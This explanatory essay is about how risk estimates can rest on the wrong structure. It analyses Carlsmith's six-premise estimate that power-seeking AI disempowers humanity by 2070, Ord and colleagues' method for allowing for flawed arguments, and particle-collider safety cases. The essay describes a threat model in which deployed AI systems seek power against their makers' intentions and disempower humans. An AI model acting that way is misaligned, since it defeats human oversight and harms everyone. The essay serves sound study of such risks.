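# How to account for the chance that a risk estimate is built on the wrong structure

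## What can be wrong with the structure of a risk estimate?

A risk estimate is the probability that someone assigns to a harmful event over some period. If the event is common, an analyst can base the estimate on past cases. Insurers, for example, know roughly how many houses burn down in a year. There are no past cases of humanity permanently losing control of its future, so people who estimate the probability of such an event tend to use a risk decomposition, which means they split the event into parts, judge each part separately and combine the judgments by arithmetic. The decomposition is a chain if the parts are steps that must all happen for the event to occur, and the analyst judges each step on the assumption that the earlier ones happened.

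Splitting a hard question into steps lets two people who disagree about the total find out which step they disagree about. But the answer then depends on the choice of steps as well as on the numbers. An analyst can judge every listed step carefully and still get a bad answer if the list leaves out a route to the catastrophe or the theory behind the steps is wrong.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) sets out a much-discussed chain of premises. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and first made it public in April 2021. The chain concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which are AI systems with advanced capability (they beat the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, research or strategy), agentic planning (they make and carry out plans toward objectives) and strategic awareness (they understand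 how gaining power would affect those plans). Each probability below assumes that all the premises above it are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
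| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, with damage above $1 trillion in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. This is the probability that all six premises hold and that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power against their makers' intentions cause an existential catastrophe. By existential catastrophe he means an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilization, which need not be extinction. The estimate excludes other bad outcomes, including cases where AI gives power to the wrong people and cases where misaligned AI ruins the future without seeking power.

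Carlsmith later raised his estimate. In May 2022 he added a note putting the probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 above 10%, but he gave no new numbers for the premises. *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* again gives "greater than 10%", this time for the chance that he lives to see humanity disempowered. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) put a "double-digit" probability on AI destroying the entire future of the human species, with no date. These figures do not form a series because they cover different events and periods. None of them comes with a step-by-step breakdown like the one from 2021, so the 2021 estimate is still the better one to analyze.

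### The arithmetic of a chain

The 80% beside premise 2 is a conditional probability: the probability that incentives are strong, given that APS systems are feasible. For any two events A and B, where A has a probability above zero, the definition is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

Multiply both sides by P(A) and the result is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). With Carlsmith's numbers, 65% × 80% gives a 52% chance that APS systems are both feasible and strongly wanted. Repeating the step for all six premises gives the chain rule:

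P(1 and 2 and … and 6) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5).

The rule is an identity. If each conditional probability on the right is replaced with the fraction that defines it, every denominator cancels the numerator before it, leaving only the probability of all six premises together. This holds whether or not the premises are independent or one causes the next, and whatever order they happen in, so multiplying is the right operation. Apart from arithmetic errors, a chain can mislead only if its inputs differ from the conditional probabilities that belong in the formula, or if someone takes the product for the probability of something other than "all six premises are true".

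A second rule handles what happens when a step fails. The law of total probability splits an event into cases that cover every possibility and do not overlap:

P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A) + P(B | not A) × P(not A).

In an appendix, Carlsmith shortens the argument to three premises by dropping the one about incentives, and he lowers his probability for premise 3 from 40% to 35%. He explains that without strong incentives, a dangerous system is less likely to look attractive to deploy. He does not say how much less likely, but the figure can be calculated from the law of total probability. He puts the probability of strong incentives at 80%, so if x is the probability of premise 3 without them, then 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × x = 35%, and x is 15%.

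The same rules can show that a set of probabilities is inconsistent, though not which of them is wrong. The short version multiplies out as 65% × 35% × 20% = 4.55%, while the long one came to 5.14%. The short version cannot be less probable, because its three premises hold in any future where all six original premises hold. Raising the 20% to 23% would fix this. The discrepancy is trivial, and Carlsmith treats small differences as noise.

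### Changing a number and changing a link

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers inside a structure that one takes as given. For example, a reader who finds Carlsmith too hopeful about premise 5 might replace his 40% with 60%, which raises the product of the six probabilities from 5.1% to 7.7%. The reader has changed one parameter but kept the same six premises, in the same relation to the catastrophe.

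There is plenty of uncertainty in the inputs. When Carlsmith put low-end and high-end values into his chain, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he reports that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. Outside reviewers' estimates varied even more, and one was 0.00002%, according to the discussion under Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* is entirely about this kind of uncertainty, and works through it to get a best estimate of 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AI.

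We can instead keep all six of Carlsmith's numbers and change a link. His chain allows a catastrophe only if premise 2 is true. But someone might build an APS system without strong incentives, for instance out of scientific curiosity, which is Carlsmith's own example. If we allow a catastrophe on that branch too, we have to add its probability to the total. The branch has probability 65% × 20% × 15% through premise 3, using the 15% worked out above. If the last three steps are as likely there as on the main path (a generous assumption, made only to get a figure), the branch adds about 0.5 percentage points and raises the total to 5.6%.

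That change is smaller than the first one, so structural changes are not always the big ones. Unlike the first, it could not have been found by varying the six numbers, because in the original chain a world without strong incentives is perfectly safe whatever the inputs. Structural uncertainty is doubt about which steps, variables, links and routes belong in the estimate, and an error range calculated inside a fixed structure includes none of it.

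Other fields make a similar distinction. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the example of an asteroid that might hit the Earth. The positions, speeds and masses of the bodies are parameters. Whether the calculation may ignore the other planets, or the inner structure of the asteroid, is a question about the model, and better telescopes will not settle it unless someone raises it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on risk assessment divides uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. The last two are both structural in the sense used here. Completeness uncertainty concerns whatever the assessment has left out. For this, the guidance includes a program of monitoring, feedback and corrective action, which is sensible because nobody can calculate the effect of what is missing.

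### Four faults and their directions

**Neglecting dependence between steps** usually makes a risk estimate built from a chain of steps too low. Each step's probability should be conditional on the earlier steps, but people often give something closer to the probability of the step on its own. Carlsmith lists this as a possible bias of his method, because it may be hard to imagine properly updating on the truth of the earlier premises.

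An invented example shows the size of the effect. Given premises 1 to 3, suppose there is an even chance that governments and companies respond competently to early accidents. Suppose also that premise 4, the trillion-dollar damage, has a 40% probability if they respond competently and 90% if they don't, which averages to Carlsmith's 65%. Once the damage has happened, suppose premise 5 has a 15% probability if they respond competently and 65% if they don't. These average to Carlsmith's 40%, but weighting them equally is wrong because the damage is evidence of an incompetent response, raising its probability from 50% to 69%. With the correct weights, premise 5 has a probability of almost 50%, and the estimate for the whole chain rises from 5.1% to 6.4%.

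The same thing happens when the steps are failures of protection. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) examines a model of AI risk made of safety layers and argues that, for someone with no evidence either way, the relations between the layers make catastrophe more probable than it first appears. Dependence can also lower the probability. For example, a trillion-dollar disaster might frighten governments into acting. Premise 4 would then make premise 5 less likely, and an analyst who ignored the connection would overestimate the risk.

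**Missing pathways** can only lower a risk estimate. The total probability of a catastrophe is the probability that it happens by a listed route plus the probability that it happens only by some other route, and the second term cannot be negative. Errors elsewhere may raise the estimate. Carlsmith says his premises yield a lower bound even for power-seeking AI before 2070 because, among other possibilities, systems that fall short of the APS definition might also seek power. He would add "a percentage point or two" for such cases and calls the adjustment unprincipled.

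On this account, the product of 5% is too low only when someone reads it as the whole risk from misaligned AI, rather than as the probability that all six premises are true. This is an easy mistake to make. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that introduced Carlsmith's draft, pointed out that he had himself treated the two as roughly equivalent. They are equivalent only if there is almost no chance of a catastrophe in which one or more premises are false.

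**Categories that distort judgment** can make an estimate too high or too low. By the chain rule, every correct way of dividing up the possibilities gives the same total, but people's judgments vary with the division. Carlsmith worries that forecasters may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case each added premise lowers the product whether or not it marks a real obstacle. Ten superfluous premises at 99% each lower it by almost a tenth. Carlsmith also notes that stating an argument in few premises can hide how many things have to go right for the conclusion to hold, which makes the estimate too high.

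The choice of which outcome to decompose also matters. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland complained that Carlsmith had framed the question around avoiding catastrophe rather than around reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Lifland suspected that this framing led both Carlsmith and his readers toward low risk estimates. When Carlsmith recast his argument as a list of ways for things to go well, he got about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, which matches his original 5% risk estimate. He gave the agreement little weight because he was by then used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

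**Unsound premises or an unsound model** can also make an estimate too high or too low. Carlsmith's chain relies on a general picture in which capable agents with the wrong objectives have reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any objective. If that picture is badly wrong about the systems people build, his numbers for premises 3 to 5 are probably too high. If it is wrong because AI systems can disempower people without planning to, the chain leaves out that route and the risk may be higher. Carlsmith has a similar doubt about his own argument. It feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are generally wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered.

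Ord and colleagues have a notation for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The number at the end of an argument is its internal probability, P(X | A): how likely the catastrophe is if the argument holds up. What a decision-maker needs is the all-things-considered probability, P(X), which also allows for argument failure, ¬A. The law of total probability connects them:

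P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A).

The new quantity, P(X | ¬A), is the fallback probability, the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is unsound. Suppose, for illustration, that the internal probability is 5% and the argument has a 30% chance of being unsound. The all-things-considered probability is then 4.1% if the fallback probability is 2%, and 8% if it is 15%. Allowing for error raises the estimate if the fallback probability is above the internal one and lowers it if it is below.

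Real estimates are seldom purely internal. Carlsmith says he tried, "hazily", to work his outside doubts into the six probabilities, so his 5% already contains some allowance for being wrong, and a reader who applied the full formula to it would count part of that allowance twice. Such an allowance can only be partial, because, as Ord and colleagues point out, an author can allow within an argument for the failure of one of its parts, for example by offering a second route to the same conclusion, but needs a further argument from outside to allow fully for the failure of the whole.

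## How does the chance of a flawed argument change a very small probability?

When an expert calculates that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, the chance that the calculation is wrong is nearly always much larger than one in a billion. Ord and colleagues (*Journal of Risk Research*, 2010) worked out what this means for anyone who has to act on such an estimate.

Their formula weights the internal probability by the chance that the argument is sound, and the fallback probability by the chance that it is not:

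P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A).

In their example, a report puts a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so they allow only one chance in a thousand that it is flawed. They also suppose that the catastrophe is unlikely even if the argument is flawed, again one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

which is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, the probability that the report's argument had been flawed would be about 99.9%. A report that calls the catastrophe impossible fares no better, because setting P(X | A) to zero leaves the second term untouched.

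The table below keeps the one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw and varies the internal probability, for two values of the fallback probability.

| Internal probability, P(X given A) | P(X) if the fallback probability is 1 in 1,000 | P(X) if the fallback probability is 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 1.01 in 10,000 |
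| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 in 1,000 |
| 5% | 4.995% | 5.005% |

In the top two rows, the internal probability no longer matters. An analyst who refines a calculation from one in a billion to one in a trillion does not help the decision-maker unless the work also makes a flaw in the argument less likely.

The bottom row barely moves, and rearranging the formula shows why:

P(X) − P(X | A) = P(¬A) × [P(X | ¬A) − P(X | A)].

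The bracket lies between −1 and 1, so the correction can never be larger than the chance of a flaw. If that chance is one in a thousand, a 5% estimate has to end up between 4.995% and 5.095%, whatever anyone believes about the fallback probability. So a small chance of error does nothing to Carlsmith's 5%, and only a large one could change it much. The reviewer who gave 0.00002% is much more exposed. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the reviewer's reasoning was unsound and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it was. The answer is then about 0.01%, 500 times the reviewer's figure. (Both percentages are invented, and the reviewer may have allowed for some error already.)

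Ord and colleagues recommend accounting for the chance of a flawed argument only when the stakes are very high, since doing so usually changes the probability by a tiny amount in absolute terms. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths is worth investigating, but the same extra chance of a house fire is not.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into theory, model and calculation to judge how likely it is to be flawed. The theory is the general background, such as Newtonian mechanics or the working assumptions of a field. The model applies the theory to the case at hand, and the calculation derives a number from the model. They ask whether the theory and the model are adequate, meaning accurate enough for the purpose, because a theory can be useful without being strictly true. Newtonian mechanics, for example, is adequate for many problems but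 useless for the orbits of electrons.

Write T for "the theory is adequate", M for "the model is adequate" and C for "the calculation is correct". By the chain rule, the probability of all three is P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C | M and T). Ord and colleagues assume that whether the sums come out right has nothing to do with whether the physics behind them fits, which simplifies the formula to

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

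If the theory and the calculation each have a 99.9% chance of being right, and the model 99%, the argument has a 98.8% chance of being right. Small chances of failure roughly add up, so the model, as the weakest part, accounts for most of the 1.2% chance of a flaw. Multiplying the three chances assumes that the failures are independent, which is a little crude. A careless author may well get both the model and the calculation wrong, and if failures tend to occur together, the product slightly understates the chance that everything is right.

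A bad theory or a bad model is a structural fault. A calculation error is neither a structural fault nor a matter of uncertain parameters, so Ord and colleagues think that dividing uncertainty into only models and parameters is too crude. An analyst could consider both carefully and never check whether the code works.

An argument can be flawed because of an error in its calculations. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because Lockheed Martin's control software used Imperial units where NASA's software expected metric ones. Some software errors appear only in extreme cases. A standard search routine in Java was in use for nine years before anyone found a bug that appeared only with very large lists.

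On March 1, 1954, the United States tested Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb, in the Pacific. Its designers predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons and got 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. The fuel was lithium deuteride, and only 40% of the lithium was the isotope lithium-6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. The designers assumed that the rest, lithium-7, would not react, but it supplied much of the energy. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, and a fisherman on a Japanese boat died. The designers understood the general physics, but their model left out a reaction, and more precise data on the lithium-6 would not have revealed the missing reaction.

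Ord and colleagues' main example of a failed theory is the Victorian physicist Lord Kelvin's calculation, from the Earth's loss of heat, that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. The true figure is about 4.5 billion. American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* shows that Kelvin went wrong by underestimating how readily heat moves through the Earth's interior. Ord and colleagues give the usual explanation, that he left out the heat from radioactivity, which was then unknown, but adding that heat to his calculation does not rescue it. John Perry, a former assistant of Kelvin's, pointed out the error in 1895, before radioactivity was discovered, and showed that convection could reconcile the physics with a much older Earth. Since Perry needed no new physics, Kelvin's failure looks like a failure of the model rather than of the theory. The caloric theory, which treated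 heat as a kind of fluid, is a clearer example of a failed theory.

### The safety of particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their method on physicists' arguments that particle colliders will not destroy the Earth. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven, New York, smashes gold nuclei together. Before it started, some people worried that it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. A stable, negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb nuclei, and might eventually convert the whole planet into strange matter. Most theorists thought such an object could not exist.

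The standard reassurance was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found a gap in this argument. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would move at close to the speed of light and probably break up when it hit another nucleus. In a collider the beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might come out almost at rest and survive.

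They therefore looked at the rare cases in which two cosmic rays collide head-on. Strangelets from such collisions would be slow and would collect in the gas that forms stars. A strangelet would eventually convert a star that contained it, releasing at least as much energy as a supernova. A typical galaxy has fewer than about five supernovae every thousand years. Dar and colleagues required that strangelets cause no more than half that number, which limits the probability of making a dangerous one to 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. RHIC was to make 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the risk was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ (two in a billion) per year of operation.

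Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in this argument. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of an error in modelling or calculation, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.3%. They conclude that this would easily exceed the estimated risk, as would a one in 10,000 chance of error in a single step.

The comparison leaves out the fallback probability, though. The 0.3% is the chance that the argument is flawed, and it has to be multiplied by the fallback probability before it can be compared with two in a billion. The product exceeds that figure only if the fallback probability is above roughly one in 1.5 million. Many people would put it higher than that, but they would need a further reason to do so, and most physicists had theoretical grounds for putting it very low.

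The two in a billion is also an upper limit, so the true risk could be zero. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent stressed this in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), a paper on how such limits had misled the people who calculated them. He worked out that the limit allowed 120 expected deaths over RHIC's planned ten years (2 × 10⁻⁸ times six billion people). Dar and colleagues had written that it was safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Over that time the limit adds up to 1, so it does not rule out the near-certain destruction of the Earth.

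Brookhaven's own safety review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza, Sandweiss and Wilczek, had a similar problem. According to Kent, its first version said that a limit of one in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error", though a risk at that limit would mean 600,000 expected deaths. After Kent's criticism, the physicists removed the phrase, declined to say what limit would be acceptable, and stressed that they found the theoretical arguments compelling by themselves. The original mistake was in interpreting the result, which doesn't obviously fit into a scheme of theory, model and calculation.

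RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out another gap. The Earth's long survival does not by itself show that planet-destroying accidents are rare in nature, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They would see a long record of survival even if such accidents were common and the Earth had been extremely lucky.

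Ord and colleagues correctly treat this as a demonstrated flaw in an important safety argument, but it affects some arguments much more than others. Dar and colleagues relied on counts of exploding stars, which astronomers could have seen from a safe distance. Tegmark and Bostrom themselves say that observations of other planets and old stars resolve the problem for every scenario except vacuum decay. In vacuum decay, space itself drops to a lower energy state and the destruction spreads at the speed of light, so nobody could see it happen elsewhere and survive.

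Their correction used the date of the Earth's formation. If vacuum decay were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before decay reached them. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, so they inferred a rate of at most one catastrophe per billion years. Using the Brookhaven review's estimate that the dangerous collisions occur at least a thousand times more often in nature than in a collider, they put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² per year.

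The repair had problems too. Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that if catastrophes destroy planets at a constant rate after the planets form, the formation date gives no information about that rate. In their extended version, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for finding loopholes and rely on the formation date only for vacuum decay. His objection is weaker for vacuum decay, which would destroy a region before its planets formed as well as after. Kent also noted that the review's most cautious assumptions reduce the factor of a thousand to ten, which would raise the limit to 10⁻¹⁰. Ord and colleagues quote the 10⁻¹² without mentioning either objection, although they do warn that it depends on a complicated model of planet formation.

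### The inequality for the Large Hadron Collider

The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN near Geneva, was black holes. The legal scholar Eric Johnson recounts the history in his chapter *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). In 1999, physicists stated that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might make them if space has extra dimensions. A 2003 CERN report relied on Hawking radiation, a predicted but unobserved process that would make small black holes evaporate. In 2004, a pioneer of the theory questioned it, and CERN commissioned another study.

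*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) combined several lines of argument and found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". They published no probability, but in a talk Mangano gave a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ for the chance that a certain white dwarf star would have survived so long if the LHC's black holes could be dangerous. That is an internal probability, and we can infer very little from its size about whether the reasoning behind it is right.

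Ord and colleagues did not estimate the risk from the LHC. They asked what someone would have to believe to find it acceptable. Because the first term of the formula cannot be negative,

P(X) ≥ P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A).

Let L be the largest acceptable number of expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, the condition is 6.5 × 10⁹ × P(X) ≤ L, and therefore

P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A) ≤ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × L.

If L is 1,000, the product on the left has to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Ord and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the safety case has only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, so the fallback probability must be below 0.15%. They think it would be too bold to assume a value that low without a substantive argument, and they conclude that the safety report should not be the final word.

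A limit of 1,000 deaths is generous, since Kent guessed that most people would tolerate at most about ten certain deaths from RHIC. If L were ten, the fallback probability would have to be below 0.0015%.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends entirely on the fallback probability, which Ord and colleagues admit nobody knows how to set. They ask for an argument that it is below 0.15%, but a physicist could just as fairly ask them for an argument that it is above 0.15%.

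### Does an unsound argument have a wrong conclusion?

A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. A reader's comment under Schneier's *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009), a blog post about Ord and colleagues' paper, gives the example of someone who publishes a proof that he will not be impaled by a pink unicorn. If one paper in 10,000 is wrong, it does not follow that he has a one in 10,000 chance of being impaled. In the debate over strangelets, Kent listed possible flaws in the limits based on astronomical evidence in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, but added that they did not weaken the theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets.

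Johnson uses error rates from other sciences to suggest a one in ten or one in 100 chance that the LHC assessment is wrong, and says this chance must mostly determine the upper limit on the risk. He acknowledges that a wrong assessment would not make the collider dangerous. But setting the limit this way means assuming that every error ends in disaster, and a limit of one in ten on the chance of destroying the Earth is of no use to a court.

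The estimate also depends on what counts as a flaw. Suppose that one paper in ten contains an error, that one error in a hundred invalidates the conclusion, and that the chance of catastrophe is 1% when the conclusion is invalid. Errors then contribute 10% × 1% × 1%, or one in 100,000, to the probability of catastrophe. Skipping the middle step gives 10% × 1%, or one in 1,000. The one-in-ten figure that Johnson borrowed can lead to this mistake because it counts flawed statistical results in two journals, most of them rounding and transcription errors.

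In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010), the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that when an argument fails, people should believe roughly what they would have believed without it. He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. The modeller may have been confused, the program may have a bug, or someone may have swapped the candidates' names when publishing the result. If any of these has happened, the model provides no information and the probability goes back to about 50%. With a 1% chance of such a failure, the incumbent's chance of winning is 99.5%.

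This also answers the objection that an error could lower a risk as easily as raise it. A bug might, for example, have hidden an even stronger lead. Alexander asks the reader to imagine a madman who says an angel gave the incumbent the same 999,999,999 chances in a billion. Nobody would accept that figure just because it was as likely to be too low as too high. An unreliable source gives us no reason to leave our starting estimate, which here is far below the madman's figure. Ord and colleagues give a similar reply. They agree that error can push an estimate either way in general, but say that when the internal probability is extremely low, practically any fallback probability will be higher.

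Doubt about a model does not always change a very small probability, as Alexander shows with the example of a lottery. Bob has bought one ticket in a lottery with a billion players. The organizers may have rigged the draw, which would make the usual model of a lottery wrong, but there is no more reason to think they rigged it for Bob than for anyone else. His chance of winning is therefore one in a billion whether or not the model is sound. A tiny probability deserves suspicion when an argument has pushed it far below where it would otherwise have been, not merely because it is tiny.

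By Alexander's rule, an argument with a 99% chance of being sound can reduce the probability of a danger by a factor of 100 at most, because the earlier probability still applies in the remaining 1% of cases. Commenters on LessWrong, the forum where he was writing, had used the cosmic-ray argument to put the chance of the LHC destroying the world at about one in 10²⁵. Alexander noted a possible gap in the simple version of that argument, since black holes made by cosmic rays might pass straight through the Earth while slower ones from the LHC might not. Dar and colleagues had found much the same gap for strangelets.

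Alexander's most extreme example is a creationist's calculation that the odds against a living cell assembling by chance are 10 to the power of 4,478,296 to one. Alexander accepts that the arithmetic may be right. But the result is the probability of one particular random process, which the creationist mistook for the probability that life arose without God.

For RHIC, the rule gives a milder answer than Ord and colleagues suggest. Suppose someone who knew the theory but not the astronomical evidence would have put the chance of disaster at one in a million. A 0.3% chance that the astronomical argument is flawed then contributes three in a billion to the risk, about the same as the published limit. If that person would have put the chance at one in a thousand, the contribution is three in a million.

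Going back to the starting estimate is only an approximation, because the way an argument fails may be informative. When the designers of Castle Bravo learned that lithium-7 reacts, they could not simply return to their earlier uncertainty about the yield, since the missing reaction could only have added energy.

### Pencils, past mistakes and the argument itself

If no argument is certain, then no argument can fully rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible mechanism for this, so the disaster seems just as likely if the pencil isn't dropped, and the expected losses cancel out.

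Another of Schneier's readers had tried to block this reply by inventing a mechanism. In this reader's "pencilet" theory, all matter is naturally pencil, and a pencil that falls fast enough will convert the universe into pencil. If the physicists who deny this have a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, and there is a one in ten chance that pencilets are real if the physicists are wrong, then dropping a pencil causes 60,000 expected deaths.

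The joke works because the one-in-ten figure is absurd. Nobody had any reason to believe in pencilets before the physicists rejected them, so a flaw in the physicists' argument would still leave no reason to believe in them. Strangelets, by contrast, had been proposed by physicists for reasons unconnected with colliders, and Kent thought the rest of the disaster would be plausible if negatively charged ones existed and RHIC could make them.

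But accepting the pencil reply means conceding that doubt about a safety argument is no reason for caution until someone shows that acting is more dangerous than not acting. The reader who came up with the unicorn example also pointed out that discoveries at the LHC might one day be necessary for human survival, in which case switching it off would also carry a risk of extinction.

Ord and colleagues also apply their argument to itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. In their opening example, the probability becomes 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million. That is still a hundred times the report's figure, so even severe doubt about their method lowers the corrected probability only tenfold.

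This is correct, but anyone could use the same arithmetic to support an alarming estimate. In a weighted average of two very unequal probabilities, the larger one dominates unless its weight is tiny. The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes this kind of reasoning in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025). He does not discuss Ord and colleagues, but criticizes longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. He complains that its defenders assign their boldest claims a 1% probability without evidence, then rely on the enormous stakes to complete the argument. He argues that most bold claims about the far future must have very low probabilities because they contradict one another. He would accept a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for the prediction that everyone in the future will be tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols.

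Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticizes, replied that his 1% only illustrated how expected value works, and that carol scenarios are far less credible than the claims in dispute. Chappell is right that a small chance of error can matter enormously, but that chance can't be derived from the formula, so Thorstad can reasonably ask where it came from.

*Advancing Certainty* (2010), a LessWrong post by a user called komponisto, argues that doubt about a model needs reasons like any other belief, and that "science has been wrong before" is a poor one. Komponisto reasons that scientists have studied Kelvin's mistake and know how to avoid it, so it should count for less against a modern calculation. Alexander replied in the comments on his own essay that the right comparison is with past scientists who also knew their predecessors' mistakes and meant not to repeat them.

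Kelvin's case supports Alexander more than either of them noted. People can't learn from a mistake without knowing what it was, and for most of the following century they told the wrong story about Kelvin's. Ord and colleagues repeated that story in a paper about scientific error. Still, komponisto is right that a general error rate is only a starting point. Dozens of hostile readers have tried to find flaws in the LHC argument, so it should be less likely to be flawed than a paper nobody has checked.

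Posts about the origins of COVID-19 (2024) and about the case for AI doom (2026) still link to Alexander's essay. A related but more formal approach has appeared in AI safety, where developers have begun to write safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines such an argument about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The researchers listed its defeaters, specific flaws that would undermine the argument, and had language models estimate the probability of each. They used a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel gives its judgments over several rounds. The models rated every defeater but one as highly likely.

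The researchers expect further work on the safety case to remove or reduce most of these flaws, and they use the probabilities to decide which to deal with first. Estimating each flaw separately is more practical than making a single guess at P(¬A), because a developer can act on a named flaw. The models' estimates varied little from run to run, but different models can give similar estimates that are all wrong. The list also leaves out any flaw nobody thought of, such as the lithium-7 in Castle Bravo.

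## How often are published arguments and calculations wrong?

Nobody has counted how often safety arguments about rare catastrophes turn out to be flawed. Researchers have counted other things, such as retracted papers, printed statistics that contradict one another, and measurements that disagree by more than they should. Each count gives a rate for one kind of error in one kind of work. Anyone who wants a value for P(¬A), the chance that an argument is unsound, has to estimate it from rates like these.

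### Retracted papers

To estimate P(¬A), Ord and colleagues started with retractions, in which a journal formally withdraws a published paper. They cited a 2007 analysis by Cokol and colleagues, which found that journals had retracted 6.3 of every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical papers from over 5,000 journals. Using a statistical model, Cokol and colleagues also estimated that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Ord and colleagues concluded that the one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw in their opening example was rather optimistic.

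The modelled range depends on why top journals retract more. Readers probably check them more closely. But top journals may also publish more surprising results, which are more often wrong, and attract more people willing to cheat. In that case, applying their retraction rate to other journals exaggerates the problem.

Estimates of how many retractions are for honest mistakes also differ. Ord and colleagues set fraud aside and relied on *Retractions in the research literature* (Nath and colleagues, 2006), which attributed 62% of 395 retractions between 1982 and 2002 to unintentional errors. A later study of 2,047 retractions attributed two-thirds of them to misconduct, according to American Medical News (2012). If the same share applied to the modelled range, honest error would account for only about 0.03% to 0.3% of papers, and a figure of one in a thousand would no longer look optimistic.

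A fabricated result is as unsound as a mistaken one, but the rate of fraud in biomedicine is a poor guide to the reliability of a physics committee's report on whether a collider will destroy the Earth. The pressures that lead people to invent clinical data hardly apply to such a committee.

Retraction rates have risen a lot since 2007. *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) covers 107 million journal and conference papers published between 1992 and 2021. Journals had retracted about 31,000 of them, or 0.03%. For papers published in 2021 the rate was 0.12%, and it had doubled about every 5.6 years. The study stops at 2021 because a retraction typically comes about two years after publication, so the rates for later years would look too low. *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic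 Lens* (2025) cites an annual rate above 0.2% for 2022, compared with 0.02% to 0.08% in older studies.

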